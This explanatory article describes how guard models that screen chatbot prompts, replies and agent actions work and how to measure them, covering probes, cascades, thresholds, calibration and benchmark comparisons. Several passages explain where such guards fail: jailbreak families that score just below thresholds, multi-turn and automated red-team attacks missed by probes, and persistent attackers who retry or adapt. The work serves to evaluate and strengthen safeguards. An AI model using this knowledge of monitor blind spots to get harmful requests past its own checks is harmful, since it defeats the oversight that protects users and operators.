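# How well guard models filter the inputs and outputs of language models

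## What guard models do and how they reach a verdict

A guard model is a program that checks what users send to a language model and what the language model writes back, and flags or blocks anything it classifies as harmful. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When the language model works as an agent, the guard can also check the agent's actions before it takes them. Most guards are themselves machine-learning models, often much smaller than the language model they check, which is called the guarded model.

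Companies run guards because a language model's own training to refuse harmful requests fails too often. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for building a separate monitor at Google DeepMind. A policy defines what counts as harmful through rules about subjects such as violence, weapons and self-harm, and policies differ between operators. Under any policy, a guard can err by letting harmful content through or by blocking harmless content.

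### One request through a guarded system

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta presented its first guard, includes the example question "How do you buy a tiger in America?" The guard first checks the question as an input and lets it through, since the person may only want to know the law. If the guard had flagged it, the operator could have stopped there and saved the computing needed to generate an answer. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such safeguards, lists this saving as one advantage of checking early.

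The guarded model now writes its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Most guards wait for the complete answer, so if a chatbot displays words as it generates them, the user may have read half of the reply before the guard reaches a verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one solution, a version of the guard that classifies each token as it appears. In the tiger example, Llama Guard checks the complete answer, which suggests stealing one from the zoo, and marks it unsafe under "criminal planning".

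In the simplest design, described by Wang and colleagues, the guard returns "allow" or "block", and the system replaces a blocked answer with a stock refusal. Live systems have more options. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions mid-conversation to steer Claude's reply, stopping the reply in a narrow set of cases, and warning or closing accounts that show a pattern of violations. The company also examines many logged interactions together, because some misuse is visible only in aggregate. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends having a way to send ambiguous cases to human review.

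According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI sometimes runs its slowest guard alongside the chat and steps in afterwards if the guard finds something. The user gets a quick reply because the chat doesn't wait for the check, but the guard can detect harm without preventing it. It therefore matters whether a reported detection rate counts harm that was detected or harm that was prevented.

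Checking the answer alone would have been enough in the tiger example, but some exchanges have to be read as a whole. Suppose a user asks whether twelve tablets of some medicine would be safe to take at once, and the model replies, "Yes, that's fine." The question is sensible, and the reply alone doesn't show what it refers to, so a guard has to read both to find the danger. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard, judges a response in the context of its prompt whenever it receives both, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange as the answer is generated, which takes about 50% more computing.

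### Guards with a fixed list of harms

The oldest of these designs still in common use is a classifier trained on a set list of harm categories. Histories of it usually start with OpenAI's moderation classifier, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). Markov, Zhang and colleagues took a lightweight GPT model and replaced its final layer, which predicts words, with eight small networks. Each network independently scores one category, such as self-harm, harassment or hateful threats. An operator flags a text when the score for any category exceeds a chosen threshold.

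Llama Guard followed in December 2023. Inan and colleagues objected that existing moderation tools did not distinguish between what a user says and what an AI system says, and that each tool enforced one fixed policy. They built their guard by taking an ordinary language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and training it further on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard receives a list of six harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any violated categories on a second line. Because the first word gives the verdict, the probability the model assigns to it can serve as a score.

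In *WildGuard* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues introduced a model from the Allen Institute for AI that classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Earlier guards had left out the refusal label. It is needed because a harm label cannot distinguish a helpful reply from a needless refusal when both are harmless, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process.

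As commonly packaged, Llama Guard 3 and *WildGuard* give the operator little to adjust. Mozilla.ai's software for Llama Guard 3 returns the written verdict without a score, although the underlying probability exists. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for *WildGuard* also lists only yes/no verdicts. According to that page, the software treats content as unsafe if it cannot parse the guard's verdict. Such failures would be counted as false alarms, whatever verdict the guard had given.

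Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. Strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe and loose mode treats them as safe, in effect giving two threshold settings. To create the label, the Qwen team trained one model to lean towards "unsafe" and another to lean towards "safe", then marked the examples on which the two disagreed as controversial. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) offers finer control, with a sensitivity setting from 0 to 1 and a choice of harm categories for each request.

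Papers from late summer 2026 still use these guards as the standard for comparison. Their delay depends heavily on how much they write. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds per check for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which writes about three tokens, and 244 milliseconds for Roblox Guard, which writes about 54. GuardReasoner, an 8-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, took 792 milliseconds. RealGuard, which reasons in internal states instead of text, took 57 milliseconds. The guard in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) generates no text. It has 0.3 billion parameters, reads the text and the category names in one pass, and has up to 17 times less delay than guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

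### Guards that read a written policy

A fixed list of harm categories fits some products badly. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same text can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. A conventional classifier cannot adjust to each product's policy because the policy is not part of its input. It learns what to flag from thousands of labelled examples, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

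OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which came out in October 2025 in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, takes a policy and the content to be checked against it. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the content, then gives a label. The operator chooses the form of the answer, from a bare 0 or 1 to a label with the rule number and a short rationale. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best in OpenAI's early tests, and putting several policies into one request slightly lowers accuracy.

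This kind of guard overlaps with the previous one. Llama Guard already received its categories as text, and Inan and colleagues had some success using it with categories it had not been trained on. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of categories and can optionally take the operator's own rules. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) trained a guard specifically for policies that users write.

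Reasoning is more likely to be worth the delay when the rules change often. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found reasoning guards 3–4% better than non-reasoning ones on custom policies, and suggests switching the reasoning off when the list of harms stays the same. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The older, non-reasoning design may therefore be both cheaper and better when the policy is stable and the harm is well understood.

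Shieldstral, a guard that Mistral released in August 2026, keeps the flexible policy and drops the written reasoning. The operator phrases the policy as a yes/no question, for instance whether the content promotes violence. The model reads question and content once, and the software takes the raw scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Call them *y* and *n*. The final score, as *Shieldstral* (2026) defines it, is

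*s* = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*))

Equal raw scores give *s* = 0.5, which is also the default threshold. If "yes" is ahead by 1, *s* is about 0.73 and the guard flags the content. If "yes" is behind by 2, *s* is about 0.12 and the guard passes it. The model has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

A guard's score between 0 and 1 is often a poor estimate of the probability that an item is harmful. If the scores were calibrated, about nine in ten of the items scored 0.9 would be harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard classify well but do worse on measures of calibration. A poorly calibrated guard can still rank items well, and an operator can find a workable threshold by trial. Bunched scores are harder to work around. When *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard,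 the scores were so close to 1 that the chosen threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and some verdicts changed from run to run. The test therefore used a majority vote over three runs.

### General models, probes and cascades

An operator can also use a general language model instead of a purpose-built guard. Kramár and colleagues tested several versions of Gemini this way. They appended the user's text to a fixed instruction, ran the model, and read the decision from its reply. This gives a verdict directly, with no score and no threshold to set. Eight other wordings of the instruction brought no significant improvement. Anthropic's classifiers are also Claude models, some only prompted and some specially trained, and several can check one conversation at once for different harms. The drawback is that a guard as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of serving each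 request.

Probes are the guards that need the least compute. While a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results to get one score per token, and averages the scores over the text. A standard function converts the average to a value between 0 and 1, which the system compares with the threshold. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage, because twenty incriminating tokens in a text of two thousand are only 1% of the tokens averaged. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried designs that use the score of the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text.

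Since the guarded model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model doing the same job, and Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to guard against misuse for cyberattacks. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) adds that a probe cannot screen a request before the guarded model has processed it, and that a company renting a closed model cannot use one because it has no access to the activations.

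A cascade combines a cheap guard with an expensive one. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the first guard is a probe with two thresholds. The system lets a request pass if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to Gemini if the score falls in between. One such pairing made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. In other cascades, the first stage can only refer items to the next stage. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm, and a reasoning guard then reviews what they find. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing. Anthropic's current system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, uses a probe as the first stage.

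The first guard in a cascade uses less compute than the second and can flag items liberally, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. But the second guard never receives the items that the first one clears, so a cascade cannot catch a higher share of harmful items than its first stage flags.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The same four counts describe how accurate a guard's verdicts are, however it reaches them. Suppose a guard checks 100 exchanges, 10 of which are actually harmful.

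| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Guard lets through | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Recall*, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag, 2 of 10, or 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 8 of 17, or 47%. More than half of this guard's flags are therefore false alarms, even though it passes nine out of ten harmless items.

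*Prevalence* is the share of all items that are harmful, here 10 of 100. Harmful items are far rarer in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled (roughly one in 2,500) and hateful threats in 0.017% (roughly one in 6,000). Precision falls as prevalence falls, even if the guard's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

The columns depend on somebody's judgment of what is harmful under some policy, and a different policy would move items from one column to the other. An item may be a prompt, an answer, an exchange or an entire conversation, and the miss rate for prompts is a poor guide to the miss rate for conversations.

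Every figure in the table also depends on the *threshold*, the score above which the guard flags an item. If the operator raised it, the same guard might flag 6 of the harmful exchanges and 3 of the harmless ones. Recall would drop to 60% and the false-positive rate to about 3%, while precision would rise to 67%.

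## Choosing the failure measure and setting the threshold

Harmful exchanges are so rare in real traffic that nearly all of a good guard's flags can be false alarms. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The guard catches 90 of the harmful exchanges but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%, so a reviewer has to read about 112 flagged exchanges for every harmful one.

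Many test sets are about half harmful, and on such a set the same guard looks excellent. The table compares the two situations, then repeats them for a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which is roughly the share of production traffic that Anthropic's current system flags. The last column is F1, the usual headline score for guards. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high:

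F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| False-positive rate | Harmful items per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 0.05% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 500 | 15.3% | 26.1% |
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 250 | 99.9% | 94.7% |

In the live traffic, the lower false-positive rate spares reviewers about 9,500 false alarms, but on the half-harmful set it raises F1 by only half a point, which most benchmark readers would ignore. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide than F1. On the live traffic, a guard that never flagged anything would be correct about 99.99% of the time, while the guard with a 1% false-positive rate is correct about 99.0%.

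Readers can repeat this calculation for any published guard if they have its recall, its false-positive rate and a guess at the prevalence. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors that watch AI agents for misbehaviour, includes the calculation for a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. Its precision is 60% when 8.1% of cases are harmful, as in the test set. Another monitor has 86% recall but flags 78% of harmless cases, so its precision is 8.9% at the same prevalence. The paper treats 8.1% as a realistic prevalence, which may be true of some deployments. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, the first monitor's precision would be about 0.2%.

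Computer security teams have long worked with ratios like this. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks. Too many false alarms can lead to missed attacks, because analysts add exceptions to any rule that fires too often, and each exception narrows what the rule can detect. Among the exceptions based on file paths that the paper examined, an attacker could exploit 64% without any extra effort.

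### F1, the ROC curve and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

F1 is useful for comparing guards at their default settings on a single test set, if the set has about the same share of harmful items as the traffic. It does not show how a guard's errors divide between flagging harmless items and missing harmful ones, which matters to most operators. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models as guards on balanced data from seven public test sets. Gemma-2-9B scored 82% and gpt-4.1-mini 84% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. But Gemma flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flagged 6% and missed 25%.

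The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that the guard gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence or on the choice of threshold, so it suits a developer who is comparing designs before a threshold has been chosen. Its weakness is that 99% of the horizontal axis lies above a false-positive rate of 1%, where hardly anyone would run a guard on live traffic.

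*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, including a simple probe, on four older open chat models and twelve families of published jailbreak prompts. Average AUROC reached 0.962, but at a 1% false-positive rate no detector caught more than 41.6% of the jailbreaks on average. One detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for a family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, because nearly all of the attacks scored just below the threshold.

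Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem. The tester first chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms, say 0.1%, then finds the threshold that produces it and reports the recall there. This is the figure to use when deciding whether to deploy a guard. It can still hide large differences between kinds of harm, and it doesn't show how recall changes at nearby false-positive rates. For one attack family, Tehabsim and colleagues saw recall climb from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A report that gave only one of those two points would be badly misleading, so it helps to ask for recall at several rates.

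### A comparison built on average F1

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compares specialised guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models on 7,232 prompts. Its main result is each model's average F1 over three test sets. NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are among the models compared, was a partner in the work. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

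The share of harmful prompts differs greatly between the sets. ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo, and about 7% of them are toxic. XSTest has 450 hand-written prompts, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe but contain alarming words. The third set, WildGuardTest, has 1,699 prompts, some synthetic and some written by people. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on every set would have an F1 of about 92% on XSTest but 70% on ToxicChat, because harmful prompts are rarer in ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis gave the sets equal weight so that ToxicChat would not dominate. One XSTest prompt therefore counts about as much as eleven ToxicChat prompts, and the average doesn't reflect the traffic that any real product would receive.

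Test sets usually differ in more than prevalence. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, report F1 scores of 88.0, 82.9 and 70.4 for one guard on three sets, with ToxicChat again the lowest. A version of the guard trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7 there, so much of the shortfall came from unfamiliar content. F1 alone cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar content from that of prevalence.

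Artificial Analysis publishes recall and specificity, which is the share of safe prompts that the guard allows, or one minus the false-positive rate. These are the more useful figures in the comparison because readers can combine them with the prevalence of unsafe prompts in their own product. The company advises consumer chat services to favour specificity, and clinical tools or child-safety systems to favour recall.

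Even these figures give only one point on each guard's ROC curve, because Artificial Analysis converted each model's usual answer into "safe" or "unsafe" and did not vary the threshold. If one guard has higher recall and another higher specificity, they may differ in quality or only in how strict their default settings are. For guards that take a written policy, the company wrote the policy, so those scores partly reflect its wording. The company scored no chatbot responses, so the results don't measure how well guards check them. Its later index, *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how reliably language models themselves refuse harmful requests, not how well guards filter them.

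A good guard can also score below a weaker one at the default threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 guards by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, covers all thresholds. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 94.1%, ahead of WildGuard with 92.7%. At the default threshold of 0.5, however, WildGuard had the higher average F1, at about 85% compared with about 83% for Qwen3Guard. An operator who chose WildGuard for its F1 might have done better with Qwen3Guard at a different threshold.

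### Setting the threshold

The operator first has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Hu writes the expected cost per item as

cost = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the prevalence, FPR is the false-positive rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that would be as costly as one miss. For the million exchanges above, the guard with a 1% false-positive rate costs 9,999 + 10λ in total. Having no guard costs 100λ, since all 100 harmful exchanges get through. The guard is therefore worth running only if a miss costs more than about 111 false alarms, even if the guard itself is free.

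Suppose a higher threshold cut this guard's false-positive rate to 0.05% and its recall to 60%. The weighted error total would then be 500 + 40λ, which is lower than at the original threshold until λ reaches about 317. Most operators would probably set λ well below 317 for rude language and choose the higher threshold, but λ would be far above 317 for help with a biological weapon.

Weighting missed harm and false alarms equally, as balanced tests in effect do, leads to odd results when harm is rare. Hu found that OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items, was the preferred model when at most 5% of content is harmful. At exactly 5%, with equal weights, it would misclassify 12% of items, against 18% for Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in the test. Flagging nothing would misclassify 5%.

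To set thresholds for their probes, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, the miss rate a weight of 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. They wanted the probe almost never to flag an ordinary request, but could accept an occasional flag on a question that looks like an attack. Although the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of the miss rate, a single miss counts for more than a single false alarm because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary requests.

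The next step is to use the prices to set a limit on false alarms, which must also fit the number that people can review. The same false-positive rate can produce very different workloads. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, describes one detector at two settings. On PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced 2.18 false alarms a day. A company monitoring only 584 packages could accept a rate of 10%, because that produced 1.24 a day. For a chatbot with a million exchanges a day and enough reviewers for 500 false alarms, the limit is 0.05%. If the guard blocks content without review, the limit is the number of legitimate users the operator is willing to turn away.

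To find the threshold, the operator runs the guard on harmless traffic, sorts the scores, and picks the value that leaves the budgeted share above it. With 10,000 harmless items and a budget of 1%, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. A budget of 0.05% leaves only five items above the threshold, so a few unusual items could determine where it falls. At the same budget, a sample of 200,000 would leave 100. Harmful items included in the sample by mistake also matter more at such low rates, since each one that scores highly pushes the threshold up.

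The harmless messages used to set the threshold should come from the product itself. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 neatly written instructions from a curated dataset, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector's false-positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model, because real prompts tended to get higher scores than the curated ones. The rate can differ even between two collections of real chats. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless messages from one public collection, WildChat, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another, LMSYS-Chat.

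The operator should measure recall only after fixing the threshold, using harmful items that weren't used to set it. The recall is often disappointing. For one detector and chat model, Tehabsim and colleagues found an average recall of 96.5% with a threshold set on curated prompts, but that threshold flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. After they reset it on real prompts, the false-positive rate fell to 5.4% and recall fell to 57%.

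Testers also need to measure recall separately for each kind of harmful input. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks written by an automated red-teaming system. Any average of these numbers depends on how many of each kind the tester included. Measured recall also depends on the labels, and the next section describes how relabelling changes it for Qwen3Guard. If recall is too low at the allowed false-alarm rate, the operator can accept more false alarms or use a cascade.

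### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

Much of this procedure would be unnecessary if a guard's score were a well-calibrated probability of harm. The operator could then flag every item that scored above 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1% when one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms (λ = 100).

The standard measure of how far a guard falls short is the expected calibration error. Researchers group the guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, meaning the probability that the guard gave to the label it chose. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

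calibration error = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts. For 800 of them, its average confidence is 97% and 87% are right. For the other 200, its average confidence is 70% and 65% are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the verdicts, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

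*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early broad test of calibration, covering nine guards and twelve datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts, by WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, by MD-Judge. Most guards were overconfident, giving most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts. On one set of these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a high F1 is not evidence that a guard's scores can be used as probabilities.

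Newer guards have not clearly solved the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* reports average errors of 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard, 10.9% for WildGuard and 9.5% for Llama Guard 3. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, has the lowest, at 8.75%. A guard's error also varies a good deal with the test data. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports errors above 48% for Google's ShieldGemma guards, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports errors between 12% and 20% for them.

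Temperature scaling is a common way to correct poorly calibrated scores. It converts the score to log-odds, divides by a constant called the temperature, and converts the result back. With a temperature of 5, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.71. Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general models on labelled examples and cut their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6. *Guarding the Meaning* reports a smaller improvement for ShieldGemma, 20% to 34%. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration when no labelled examples are available. This method corrects a guard's general bias towards one label, and they found it especially effective for prompts.

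Temperature scaling makes a guard's scores more accurate as probabilities, but it keeps all items in the same order, so it cannot help the guard catch more harm at a given false-positive rate. Choosing which items to send to human reviewers also depends on ranking, in this case how well confidence ranks the guard's errors. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the verdicts for review, the error rate fell from 17% overall to 8% on the remaining half for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B.

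Calibration also depends on prevalence, which is easy to overlook because most published tests use data with many harmful items. If a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the items are harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that an item is harmful. In traffic where one item in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. The operator can correct for this with a good estimate of the live prevalence, but that is hard to get. Setting the threshold on harmless traffic needs no such estimate and works with any guard that ranks items well.

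### Items, conversations and people

A guard's error rate can be many times higher when counted per conversation than per message. If a guard flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. To keep the rate per conversation at 1%, the rate per message would have to be about 0.05%.

The operator can instead set the limit on false alarms directly for the larger unit. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) does this for a detector that looks for coordinated probing of a computer system by many software agents. The method takes the highest score from each of 299 harmless streams of requests, then sets the threshold so that about 1% of whole streams would trigger an alarm. A chatbot operator could do the same with conversations or user accounts.

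For harmful use, it matters whether failure is measured per attempt or over several attempts, because people can try again. If a guard has an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores the safeguards of language models by the chance that a single attempt breaks them. In November 2026, its figures for chemical-weapons misuse were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Over ten independent attempts, those would rise to about 13% and 44%.

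However, real attempts are not independent, because guards miss some kinds of attack much more often than others. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector running on the chat model Llama-3 caught 96% of the prompts in one attack family and 0.2% of those in another. A guard that always missed one of ten kinds of attack and always caught the other nine would have a miss rate of 10%. Someone who picked one kind at random and repeated it ten times would have a 10% chance of getting through, and if the first attempt worked, all ten would. Someone who tried all ten kinds would be certain to get through once. The 65% figure for independent attempts is too high for the first attacker and too low for the second.

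A person who sees which requests the guard blocks can also adjust the next one, so the tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. Resending the same text usually doesn't help, since many guards give the same verdict on the same input each time.

The operator's response also changes the calculation. If the operator closes an account at the first flag and the person cannot open another, a harmful request gets past the guard only if the first attempt does. This lowers the chance from 65% to 10%, assuming independent attempts. If the operator only blocks each flagged message, the person can keep trying. A test meant to predict how many persistent attackers will succeed therefore has to allow repeated attempts under the live product's account rules and count the people who get through.

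## Comparing guard models on labelled test sets

Researchers measure recall and false-positive rates on labelled test sets, which are collections of prompts or exchanges already marked as harmful or harmless. Results for the same guard can differ widely between sets. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25% of harmful prompts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) but 89% in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026). Both tests used the 20-billion-parameter version, so the gap must come from the items, the labels or the way the researchers ran the guard.

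### How to run a fair comparison

The policy has to come first because every label depends on it. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that each public dataset has its own definition of harm, and that some label the prompt alone while others label a question together with its answer. When its researchers checked samples from several datasets against a single policy, they had to reverse some of the labels. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, found the same inconsistency and built a set of 32,460 human-labelled items with one list of 15 harm categories.

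A guard model's score also depends on whose policy the test uses. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the Llama Guard models were trained and tested under one fixed list of harms. A test that used this list would probably favour Llama Guard over guards developed with a different one.

The harmful and harmless items should come from the same sources. If the harmful prompts come from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from a cookery forum, a guard can tell them apart by subject or writing style. For example, a test set that includes a prompt about poisoning a neighbour's dog should also include a harmless one about a dog that has eaten rat poison.

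At least two people should then label every item without seeing each other's labels or any guard's verdict. Items they still disagree on after discussion are worth keeping in a separate group, because dropping them makes every guard look better than it will be on real traffic, where unclear cases are common.

Each guard should run in the format its developers designed. *UniGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a comparison that uses each developer's recommended settings and converts the guards' labels to "safe" or "unsafe". Changing the output format, or the code that interprets it, can change the measured recall. Harsh and colleagues asked GuardReasoner for a one-word verdict, although it normally writes out its reasoning first, so its recall of 51% may be too low. Waibl and colleagues saw ThinkGuard's recall rise by 9 points between two runs, mainly because they had changed the code that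 converts its replies into verdicts.

General models have no such format, and wording that suits one can make another less accurate. GPT-5.2 classified 94% of prompts correctly with a one-line question, but 86% with a longer, policy-style instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer instruction, rising from 75% to 85%. Waibl and colleagues gave every general model the short question, which treats them all alike but understates how accurate Claude can be. The tester also needs a rule for replies that contain no verdict. The general model gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict for about 20% of prompts, and its published recall of 62% excludes those prompts.

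The last step is to report how uncertain the results are. Qwen3Guard's recall in *BELLS-O* was 94.9% on 1,100 harmful prompts, with a 95% interval from 93.4% to 96.1%. It flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but this doesn't mean its false-positive rate is zero. When a guard flags none of *n* harmless items, the upper end of the interval that Waibl and colleagues use is

upper limit = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

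For 300 items the limit is 1.3%, which could mean 13,000 false alarms in a day of a million exchanges. To show that a guard's false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 7,700 harmless items with no flags.

When two guards have judged the same items, it is better to compare them item by item than to check whether their intervals overlap. McNemar's test does this by counting only the harmful prompts on which the guards disagree. If guard A alone catches *b* of them and guard B alone catches *c*, the test statistic is

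χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Qwen3Guard caught 29 prompts that IBM's Granite Guardian missed, and Granite Guardian caught 9 that Qwen3Guard missed. The statistic is 9.5, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time if the guards were equally good. Against Ministral 3B, a small general model from Mistral, the counts were 46 for Qwen3Guard and 25 for Ministral. The difference in recall is slightly larger, but the statistic is only 5.6 and the probability 1.8%. Waibl and colleagues tested ten pairs and therefore required a probability below 0.5%, so they count only Qwen3Guard's lead over Granite Guardian as a real difference.

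### Fourteen guards on 79,331 prompts

Harsh and colleagues at the company Domyn ran one of the largest comparisons of open guards. They combined four public datasets and sorted the content into eight categories, including violence and profanity. About 55% of the 79,331 prompts are harmful. The table shows nine of the fourteen guards they tested, with false-positive rates calculated from the published recall and precision.

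| Guard | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 77% | 75% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 74% | 73% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 69% | 77% | 25% |
| PoliteGuard (Intel) | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 45% | 82% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 25% | 81% | 7% |
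| MetaHateBERT | 16% | 65% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they think a miss does more damage than a false alarm, and they conclude that the guards near the bottom are dangerously conservative. The false-positive rates make the ranking less convincing. Qwen3Guard comes first but flags nearly half of the harmless prompts. PoliteGuard is in the middle of the full ranking, although it flags harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. It is a politeness classifier, and the test counted "impolite" as "unsafe".

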